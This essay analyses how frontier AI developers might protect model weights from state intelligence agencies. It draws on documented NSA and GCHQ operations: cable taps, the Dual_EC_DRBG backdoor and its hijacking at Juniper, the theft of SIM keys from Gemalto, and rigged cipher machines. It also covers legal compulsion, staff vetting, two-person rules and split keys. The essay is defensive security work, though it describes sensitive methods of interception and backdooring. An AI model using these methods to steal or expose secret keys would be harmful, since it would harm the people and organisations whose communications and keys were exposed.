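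Google encrypted the connection between its users and its outer servers, but not the traffic between its own data centres, which it treated as private. An NSA sketch had a smiley face beside the point where Google removed the encryption.

This is grade two evidence, and the exact count comes from the agency's own records. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, denied that the agency had broken into the companies' servers or databases. His denial is compatible with the documents, which describe taps on the cables between the servers.

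Google was already encrypting these links when the report appeared, and had sped up the work after the first Snowden stories that June. Yahoo promised in November to do the same and finished by the end of March 2014. Encryption is a good defence against this kind of tap because the agency can still copy the traffic but needs a key or a flaw in the encryption to read it. Snowden said in 2013 that people could rely on strong, properly implemented encryption, but that the NSA often got round it through the weakly protected computers at either end.

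If the company itself sent its weights between data centres, an output cap would not protect them from such a tap, which copies everything sent over the link. Their security would then depend on the link's encryption.

### BULLRUN and the random number generator

In September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica published documents about BULLRUN, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption. A related budget item, the SIGINT Enabling Project, received $254.9 million for 2013, about ten times what the GENIE budget set aside for covert purchases of software flaws. According to the budget pages, the project worked with American and foreign technology companies, openly or covertly, to influence the design of their products. Its aims included putting weaknesses into commercial encryption systems and shaping the standards for public-key cryptography, which lets two machines that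 share no secret agree on a key over an open line.

The budget is good evidence of what the agency aimed to do and of the funding for it. The published pages don't show which products the agency managed to weaken, so a customer can't tell from them which ones to avoid.

The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which devices make their keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the rest of the encryption is. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes how NIST and the NSA released the generator in 2005 and 2006 with very little explanation. This puzzled cryptographers at the time because it was a poor generator even apart from any backdoor.

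In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a worse problem. The generator relies on two published constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number relating the two and used it to predict the generator's later output. NIST answered press criticism by saying it had no evidence that anyone held such a number, and the standard stayed in place for years.

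The New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly agreeing to weaken anything. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Nobody has published the secret number or shown the NSA using it. Green argued in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that a backdoor can never be proven absolutely, because some innocent explanation could always fit, so investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences. The pattern here is strong because the mathematics allows a backdoor, the NSA had a budget for creating backdoors, and the agency reportedly paid to spread the product.

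An attacker can also take over a backdoor that someone else designed. Juniper's firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with the company's own constant. Researchers who examined the unauthorised code that Juniper announced in 2015 found that an intruder had replaced this constant with another, which probably let the intruder decrypt private traffic passing through those firewalls.

### Keys from a supplier

A SIM card and the mobile operator share a secret key that protects the phone's calls and data over the air. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing GCHQ documents from 2010, that a joint GCHQ and NSA team had broken into the network of Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about two billion SIM cards a year. The team searched the communications of employees at Gemalto and elsewhere for files of keys being sent to operators. With the keys, the agencies could decrypt intercepted mobile traffic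 without asking an operator or leaving a trace on its network.

Gemalto replied six days later. It had found two sophisticated intrusions from 2010 and thought GCHQ and the NSA had probably carried out the operation. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. By 2010 it was using a secure transfer system with most customers, and it said stolen keys would have exposed only older, second-generation networks. It also said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents.

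The two accounts agree that the agencies broke in but differ on what they took. GCHQ had reason to exaggerate its success to colleagues, and Gemalto to play down its loss to customers. Gemalto also took only six days to reconstruct events from five years earlier. Its last point is the most useful check on GCHQ's account because it suggests that some of the keys came from other suppliers.

Manufacturers put a unique secret key into each AI accelerator, as they do with SIM cards. The SIM card system needs a second copy of every key, so somebody has to store and send long lists of keys. Attestation can avoid this because the verifying machine needs only the public key that matches the chip's secret key. A buyer should therefore insist that the secret key is generated inside the chip, or at least that the manufacturer destroys its copy. Otherwise the manufacturer's list of keys becomes as attractive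 a target as Gemalto's.

An intelligence agency can also own a supplier instead of stealing from it. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. The company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies rigged the machines so that they could break the codes much faster than customers believed possible. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

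Customers had grounds for suspicion. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the rigging. A security questionnaire or an interview with the sales team would not have exposed the rigging, since the company's own staff could not detect it.

In November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a second Swiss maker, Omnisec, had also sold manipulated devices and had links to US intelligence. If so, a customer who bought one device from each company and connected them in series would have gained little extra security, even though the companies were competitors.

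### The rules for links in the SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows no network links between Weight Enclaves and requires whole models to travel only on encrypted media, so a tap like MUSCULAR would have no bulk transfers of weights to copy. It would still intercept the SL5 Network's other encrypted traffic, including research code, experiment results and the work of staff in remote offices.

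The first of the two encryption devices on each link between sites encrypts the traffic, and the second encrypts the result, so an attacker has to defeat both. The Task Force took the idea from the NSA's "Rule of Two", part of a programme that lets government customers protect classified information with two layers of commercial products. The NSA itself relies on this arrangement, which is a reason to think it works against foreign attackers.

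The devices must contain cryptographic modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, which requires them to resist physical tampering. Laboratories test whether a module carries out approved methods correctly and protects its keys, but not whether those methods are sound. Dual_EC_DRBG was on NIST's approved list until 2014, so a product that used the suspect generator could pass validation.

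Government agencies and their contractors can obtain higher-grade devices, which the NSA certifies as Type 1. The Task Force says these may be preferable if the government cooperates, and lists as an open question whether Level 3 is good enough for the attacker it has in mind. Type 1 is probably the better choice against a foreign agency, because the NSA protects American secrets with such devices and would be taking a large risk if it weakened them. But a company that wants protection from the NSA itself would be relying on devices that the NSA certifies.

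Any Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit or a carrier with an alarm. The government's rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the Task Force requires it for encrypted traffic as well. An attacker would then have to open the conduit unnoticed before starting on the encryption. This physical protection is practical between neighbouring buildings but not along a thousand kilometres of cable, so a long link depends on its encryption devices.

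Using two devices in series also makes a breakdown more likely. If each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the link would be down for about 17 hours a year, instead of nine with one device. The Task Force wants devices that stop all traffic when they fail, but has not yet decided how to provide spares. A company should arrange spares before it opens the site, because staff under pressure to restore a link might otherwise be tempted to bypass a device.

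### What a second supplier adds

The Task Force's guidance says using two suppliers protects against flaws specific to one of them, such as flaws in a device's firmware, circuits or handling of keys. In the earlier example, the second device cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, given a 10 percent chance that an agency had compromised each supplier.

However, both devices may follow the same public standard. If that standard is weak, an attacker who knows the weakness may be able to defeat both layers the same way. The table adds a 5 percent chance that the attacker can break a given family of cryptographic methods. The figures are illustrative.

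| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can read the link |
|---|---|
| One device | 14.5% |
| Two suppliers, same family of methods | About 6% |
| Two suppliers, two unrelated families | About 2% |
| Two suppliers, if the cryptography were certain to hold | 1% |

In the second row, most of the remaining risk comes from the shared mathematics, so adding a third or fourth supplier would still leave a risk of at least 5 percent. Using a different family of methods in each device removes most of that risk. The draft does not require this, since its encryption controls specify the number of suppliers and the validation level but not the methods.

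Two suppliers may also depend on the same chip maker or the same software library for their random numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG was dangerous because it could be built into many companies' products. Common ownership or pressure from one government creates the same problem, as Crypto AG and perhaps Omnisec illustrate. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers or companies. A stricter definition would also require different owners, home countries and critical components.

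### Training across sites

The Task Force has not settled whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state. As a precaution, it bans network links between enclaves, but it invites evidence that would justify relaxing the ban.

The burden falls mainly on training. In ordinary training, machines combine their updates to the weights after every step, and a large run has many thousands of steps. Under the Task Force's speculative idea of sending the updates by courier once a day, a 90-day run would have only 90 exchanges. Between exchanges, each site would train alone and its copy of the model would diverge from the others.

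A company could avoid the problem by training each model at a single site, but it would need a very large building with enough power. It could also use its other sites for separate jobs, such as running finished models.

Sending the weights by courier is also risky, because the NSA was good at intercepting parcels and a single encrypted drive holds the whole model. But the company knows when a drive goes missing, whereas a cable tap can copy traffic unnoticed for years. A missing drive is also harmless unless someone gets the key or breaks the encryption.

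### Three findings from 2026

Work by AI models in late 2026 changed what outsiders know about the standards behind these designs. The first result, which was reassuring, concerned a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000. Elliptic curves are the mathematical objects behind much public-key cryptography. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for NIST's curves without explaining them. After Dual_EC_DRBG, some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023), a post on Schneier's blog, pointed out that the curves and Dual_EC_DRBG are separate cases.

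Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with computer clock times from 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and confirmed the result. The usual story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and then forgot the exact words.

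The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no rule that explains why half are missing. This hardly revives the suspicion of sabotage, because choosing one seed out of two would give a saboteur very little chance of getting a rare weak curve. A deliberate backdoor in these curves is now much less plausible, but they could still have a mathematical weakness that nobody intended.

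On 30 November Anthropic published the second result, a new quantum attack on some problems based on structured lattices. These are grids of points with a regular pattern that makes calculations efficient, and several of NIST's new post-quantum standards rely on them. The standards are meant to resist quantum computers and replace today's public-key methods, which such computers could break if engineers manage to build large enough ones.

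CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would need vastly more computation against NIST's standards than older attacks that were already far from feasible. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the regular pattern. But the panel expected the attack to improve soon, and did not know whether improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the standards in practice. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

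NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. It also called on the cryptography community to re-evaluate its projections in view of what AI tools can now do.

The third finding is the most serious for current systems and the least public. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reported that this notice called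 the discoveries a significant threat and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The statement does not name any affected method. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies are restricting access to the research.

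Outsiders therefore can't judge how bad the weaknesses are or which products they affect. The best public clue is the companies' schedule for moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had expected to do this several years from now, but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Because the change is expensive, the new schedule suggests they don't consider the danger remote.

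### Designing for standards that may fail

RAND's definition of OC5 includes expertise years ahead of the public. Two companies found these weaknesses independently within months, using models that did not exist a few years ago. A signals intelligence agency with decades of experience could have found some of them earlier, as the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis, though there is no public evidence that any agency did. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, so at least one Five Eyes government now knows of them. A design that relies on every current standard holding is therefore built to stop a weaker attacker than OC5.

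The remedy is to expect that some method will fail and to limit the damage. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, described this ability to switch, rather than trust in a single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. Products that combine schemes are becoming easier to buy. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that NIST has confirmed how products combining old and new key-agreement methods can pass FIPS 140 validation.

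For links between its own sites, a company can also generate secret keys on its premises and have trusted staff carry them to both ends, so the devices don't have to agree on keys over the line. The link's secrecy would then not depend on public-key cryptography, but it would still depend on the cipher that encrypts the data and on the people carrying the keys. This suits a handful of fixed sites much better than a public service with millions of users.

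Cryptography is harder to replace in chips than in links. The signatures that secure boot and attestation rely on also use public-key cryptography. An attacker who could forge them could pass off malicious firmware as the manufacturer's, or an altered machine as unaltered. If the manufacturer builds the signature method into the hardware along with the keys, the owner may be unable to replace it. The NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

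The official timetable allows this mistake. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older methods. According to Ivezic, the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families in use, only after 2030. A site that met the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 could therefore open with methods that NIST was about to deprecate. Version 0.1 of the draft is meant to cover decisions that take years to prepare, so it should require post-quantum signatures in accelerators.

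Waiting to upgrade also exposes any traffic recorded in the meantime, which a later upgrade can't protect. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they are able to. If a company sends its weights between data centres today over an ordinary encrypted link, an agency can record and store the traffic. The weights may be worth less commercially by the time anyone can decrypt them, since newer models will have overtaken them. But any dangerous abilities the model has would remain, and research methods and long-lived keys may keep their value for longer.

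## The company's own government and its allies

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will find their weights significantly harder to protect if their own country's intelligence services have a history of hacking or physical operations at home, but it names no country and does not adjust its scores for such cases. A home government can order a company to cooperate, forbid it to tell anyone and punish it for refusing, and better shielding does not protect weights from a court order.

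### One agency in two roles

The NSA is a foreign spy agency to Mistral in Paris and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. American law places few limits on what the agency collects from foreigners abroad, and the president alone set some of those limits. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes the restrictions in Executive Order 14086, which cover all signals intelligence, as self-imposed. The order bars agencies from taking trade secrets to help American companies compete, but lets them do so to protect national security. A government that considers frontier AI a military asset could easily justify taking a rival's weights on that ground. Being in an allied country offers limited protection, as the hack of the Belgian telecom company Belgacom showed.

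The NSA is part of OpenAI and Anthropic's home government. It generally needs an individual court order to carry out electronic surveillance of an American company inside the United States, so a secret break-in would probably be illegal. The government also has less reason to try one, because it can buy the company's services, ask for help or issue an order. Chinese agencies are likely thieves of Anthropic's model weights, but they are part of DeepSeek's home government.

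A company's location only partly determines which governments have legal power over it. A French developer that rents American servers relies on a provider that must obey American orders, and an American company with British customers has to deal with British law.

### Section 702 and PRISM

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The NSA uses this power to collect communications from large internet companies through PRISM, a programme that Snowden's documents revealed in June 2013.

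Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to a special court. If the court approves them, the government sends directives to companies and chooses targets by details such as an email address or phone number. The government had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

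Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The court had reportedly approved a year's surveillance in March, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The end date is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Until then, a company that refuses a directive risks being held in contempt (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Companies can challenge directives, but in 2008 the court ruled that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier law even after that law had expired.

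By 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, a much higher bar for spying on a privately owned foreign AI company. But in June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, so foreign companies cannot be sure the power will disappear.

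The government could not plausibly use Section 702 to obtain an American developer's own weights, because the developer is not a lawful target. It could probably use the law to obtain a foreign user's conversations with the developer's chatbot. An isolated network would not prevent this, since the developer itself would hand over the data.

A foreign developer is more exposed if it keeps its weights with an American cloud provider. Apple lists photos, email and device backups stored in its cloud among the data a FISA order can require, and a file of weights in a rented account is not obviously different. Goitein (2026) told Congress that a 2024 law had extended this power to cover "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The power now covers service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, plausibly including data centre operators.

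Encryption helps a foreign developer if the provider doesn't hold the keys. But the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, so a developer using rented machines would also depend on confidential computing, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Orders to keep quiet

The government usually uses these powers in secret. A company that receives a Section 702 directive must help in a way that keeps the collection secret. The court's March order was still unpublished in December. The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records without going to a judge by sending a national security letter, which the recipient is usually forbidden to disclose.

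Although a secrecy order cannot itself transfer weights, it removes a safeguard, because customers, outside auditors and most of the company's staff cannot object to something they don't know about. It also makes the public record one-sided. Outsiders learned about the NSA's hacking partly because victims found the malware and talked about it, but a company under a secrecy order may know exactly what happened and be unable to say so.

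### Britain's notice to Apple

The best-documented recent case of compulsion by a Five Eyes government involves a technical capability notice. Britain's Home Secretary can use this notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, to secretly order a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers, according to the civil rights group Liberty (2026). The notice requires the company to be able to hand over data, but the authorities still need a warrant to get the data.

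Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the accounts even if a court orders it to. According to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, the Home Secretary demanded that Apple keep the ability to read them. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, apparently complying with the demand.

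A court filing showed that Britain's order would have covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The US government objected, and in August 2025 it announced that Britain had agreed to back down. Britain then issued another order, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. A home government can therefore help a company resist an ally's demands, though in this case its help did not end them.

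For almost two years British officials would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. Then, on 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges, wrote in their public decision, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, that they had held one part of the hearing without the campaign groups and another without Apple. They also issued two further judgments that the public cannot read.

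Britain probably could not use such a notice to obtain weights directly, because the powers concern communications and a developer's own model is not a customer's message. A notice might more plausibly require a developer to keep users' conversations readable.

The precedent still matters for SL5 because the order concerned the design of a product. A company that served its model from RAND's proposed device, which cannot output the weights, could truthfully tell a court that it could not comply with a demand for a copy. Apple was in that position with its users' data, and the British government responded by demanding a different design. A state with similar powers over AI developers could demand a redesign too.

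| Power | What it compels | Could it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | An American provider's help in collecting foreigners' communications | Not an American developer's own; possibly a foreign developer's, if an American provider can read them |
| Individual FISA order | Surveillance of a foreign power or its agent | Only if the developer or its staff fit that description |
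| Secrecy order | Silence | No, but it can hide the use of other powers |
| British technical capability notice | Changes to a service, so that the company can answer later warrants | Probably not directly; similar powers could weaken a design that protects them |

### "NSA personnel (under cover)"

An agency can also work through people inside a company without any public order. *Core Secrets* (Maass and Poitras, 2014) described documents from Snowden's archive suggesting that the NSA had used undercover operatives to gain access to sensitive systems in the global communications industry. According to the documents, agency staff also worked in China, Germany and South Korea on programmes that used "physical subversion" to compromise networks and devices.

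The main document is a 13-page summary of a programme called Sentry Eagle. It lists facts that the NSA considered among its most closely guarded, including that the agency worked with American and foreign companies to weaken their encryption. A single item covers undercover staff. *NSA Has Undercover Operatives in Foreign Companies* (Schneier, 2014) quotes that item, which refers to "NSA personnel (under cover)" in connection with "specific commercial entities (A/B/C)".

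The letters A/B/C usually stand for American companies in the document, but in one place they include foreign ones, so the headline on Schneier's post is more definite than the text. The document gives very little information, and no names or numbers. It is unclear whether the operatives had jobs at the companies or only visited under a false identity, or whether the companies knew who they were. The NSA refused to clarify.

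This is grade one evidence. An agency with no undercover staff has no reason to classify facts about them, so some undercover activity probably took place. The document doesn't show that it was common, or that the NSA would do the same at an American AI company today.

RAND's list of attack vectors includes planting a job candidate and obtaining access with the organisation's own approval. RAND found an emerging consensus among its experts that insiders are a significant risk and that guarding against them deserves a lot of effort. But in the published documents, the agencies usually got what they wanted without an insider. They hacked Belgacom's engineers to steal credentials and Huawei to steal source code, and they worked on encryption standards from outside the companies that used them.

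### Vetting the people who can reach the weights

To protect against insiders, the Task Force uses five sensitivity levels, which it considers the strongest private substitute for government clearances. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access and Level 5 covers the custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US clearance application form, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them.

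Obligations increase with each level. Staff at Level 3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at Level 4 also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at Level 1 and every 13 months at Level 5. This difference is surprisingly small given how much more damage a custodian could do, though the company also monitors custodians much more closely between screenings.

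The Task Force concedes that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and state law in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors staff. The Task Force has also not decided how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. A company cannot get clearances for its employees on its own, because each applicant needs a US agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information, according to a separate RAND study of government vetting.

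The draft therefore also relies on two-person rules. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must be a Level 5 custodian. The Task Force suggests enforcing this by splitting the secret between them so that neither can act alone.

To see the benefit, suppose an agency has an independent 2 percent chance of having recruited or planted each person who can approve an operation.

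| People with approval rights | Chance of at least one compromised person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 40 | 55% | 19% |

With 20 people, requiring two approvals cuts the risk from 33 to 6 percent. Halving the number of people then cuts it to 1.6 percent, which supports the experts who told RAND that at most a few dozen people should have access to weights. The company can reduce the risk further by rotating the pairs, as NIST's guidance suggests, because two compromised people would then have to wait until they were on duty together. But an agency that has recruited one employee may use that person to find a second, so the real risks would be higher than those in the table.

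These security measures don't help against a lawful order. If a court orders the company to copy its weights, the company will instruct two custodians to do it, and both will be following the rules. Vetting is also a poor way to find an undercover officer from the company's own country, who would have a genuine passport and no suspicious foreign contacts.

### Asking the agencies for help

Many parts of SL5 depend on intelligence agencies. The Task Force took its rules for secure rooms from the US intelligence community, and it took its shielded-rack specification and paired encryption devices from the NSA. It suggests that the government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some chips, although private companies can use the programme only as government contractors. RAND wants the national security community to recommend suppliers and give specialised advice. The experts RAND thanked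 in 2024 included Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, and Anne Neuberger, who once ran the NSA's cybersecurity directorate.

The case for this help is strong. Many state attacks never become public, so a company that relies on published sources alone will miss much of what it needs to defend against. The agencies have protected secrets from capable spies for decades, and they can check applicants against records that companies may not see. Like American developers, they also want to keep frontier models away from rival states.

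Government policy has moved in the same direction. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The memorandum listed help with personnel vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Nevo has proposed a national programme covering staff, buildings, hardware and software. The SL5 Task Force hopes to set up continuing collaboration between the government and the AI companies.

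The objection to government help is that the agency providing it may also be the attacker. When vetting staff, it could clear one of its own officers, and it could recommend a supplier it controls, as the CIA controlled Crypto AG. It would also learn the layout of the site, the names of the custodians and the flaws inspectors had found but the company had not yet fixed.

Even an honest agency can lose control of sensitive information. The CIA and apparently the NSA lost control of their own hacking tools, and in 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A file of AI employees' debts, relationships and foreign relatives would be very useful to anyone planning to bribe or blackmail them. Files that a company collects itself carry the same risk.

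How much trust a company needs depends on the kind of help.

| Help from the agencies | Can the company check it? |
|---|---|
| Specifications for walls and shielding | Yes, it can measure the finished room or rack |
| Two encryption devices from different makers | Partly; the principle is public, but each device needs its own check |
| NSA-certified Type 1 encryption devices | Hardly, because the designs are secret |
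| Recommended suppliers | Partly, by inspecting what they deliver |
| Staff vetting | Hardly, because the records are secret |

An independent engineer can test whether a rack weakens a signal by 100 decibels, so the NSA would gain nothing by publishing a false number. A company can therefore accept the specifications freely, although its engineers still have to ask whether the agency left something out.

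A company shouldn't rely on secret government help alone. An American company worried mainly about China should probably accept government vetting, but also run its own checks and never let a government recommendation override a bad result from them. It could also encrypt a link with both a Type 1 device, which the NSA certifies, and a commercial device from a foreign maker, so that neither the NSA nor the maker alone could read the traffic.

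The problem is worse in some countries than in others because their agencies are structured differently. The NSA both attacks and defends, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is separate from the foreign intelligence service, so a French company can get defensive advice without going directly to that service. American companies can go to NIST or CISA, which do not spy on foreigners. But that separation is incomplete, since NIST adopted a suspect random number generator that came from the NSA.

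### Pressure in the open

In 2026 the US government's conflicts with AI companies were mostly public. The most serious began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Next Web and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer have followed the litigation.

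The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument is awkward for SL5, which is meant to keep control of the weights with the developer. A government that distrusts that control has a motive to obtain a copy it can run itself, though nothing in the reported dispute suggests that the Pentagon tried to steal one.

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. The request was understandable, given the weaknesses the companies had found, but the NSA can also benefit from such weaknesses while they remain secret.

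Two other episodes show how quickly the government can become involved in a company's models. In June the Commerce Department placed controls on certain Anthropic models, and Anthropic began restoring access only after the department lifted them on 30 June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that President Trump, in the same month, ordered an NSA-led group to draw up a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Access to a model need not include a copy of its weights, and a developer should settle in writing whether it does before agreeing to give access.

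These events show open pressure and are not evidence of covert theft. If anything, they suggest theft is less likely, since a government that can designate, regulate or negotiate has less need to steal. But they also show that an American developer and its government can want different things, which weakens the argument that shared interests make the agencies safe partners. The companies could at least respond to this pressure in court and in public.

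### Defences that do not depend on who the attacker is

A company can reduce its dependence on any one government by splitting keys between countries. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them are enough to rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it.

A company could split the key to its encrypted model weights into five shares, any three of which can decrypt them, and place two shares in Five Eyes countries and three elsewhere. Even if the alliance compelled both holders in its countries to cooperate, it could not decrypt the weights with their shares alone. To stop the other three holders from decrypting the weights without permission, the company can encrypt them a second time with its own key. The holders have to be independent of the company, because a foreign subsidiary usually obeys its parent,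 and a court can give orders to the parent. The Task Force recommends split secrets for important operations but does not ask companies to spread them across borders.

Split keys protect weights only in storage or in transit between sites. A running model needs its weights in readable form inside the accelerators, which are in one country and subject to its laws. Split keys are therefore best suited to backups and to the encrypted media that carry models between enclaves. The home government might also forbid the arrangement, for example through export controls.

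Open verification addresses a different risk, that an agency or supplier has hidden a backdoor in the equipment. If the company publishes a component's design and the mathematical proofs about it, experts in any country can check them, and a backdoor would have to go unnoticed by all of those experts. The simple device that enforces the output cap is the best candidate for this. Publishing a design also helps attackers look for mistakes, but OC5 attackers would probably obtain it anyway. Someone still has to confirm that the installed device matches the published design, and that check would be more convincing if inspectors from two or more countries did it with their own instruments.

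The Task Force's draft relies on self-certification of secure rooms. The usual alternative is government accreditation, but that again makes the company depend on a government that may be an attacker. Independent auditors from several countries would avoid the weaknesses of both approaches, provided that the company cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

Auditors who rely on interviews will learn nothing from staff under a secrecy order, so they should measure outgoing data directly. The boundary device could sign a running total of the data that leaves and send it over a one-way link to auditors in another country. They would see an unusually large transfer no matter who ordered it. A government could tell the company to cut the link, but the auditors would notice that the totals had stopped arriving.
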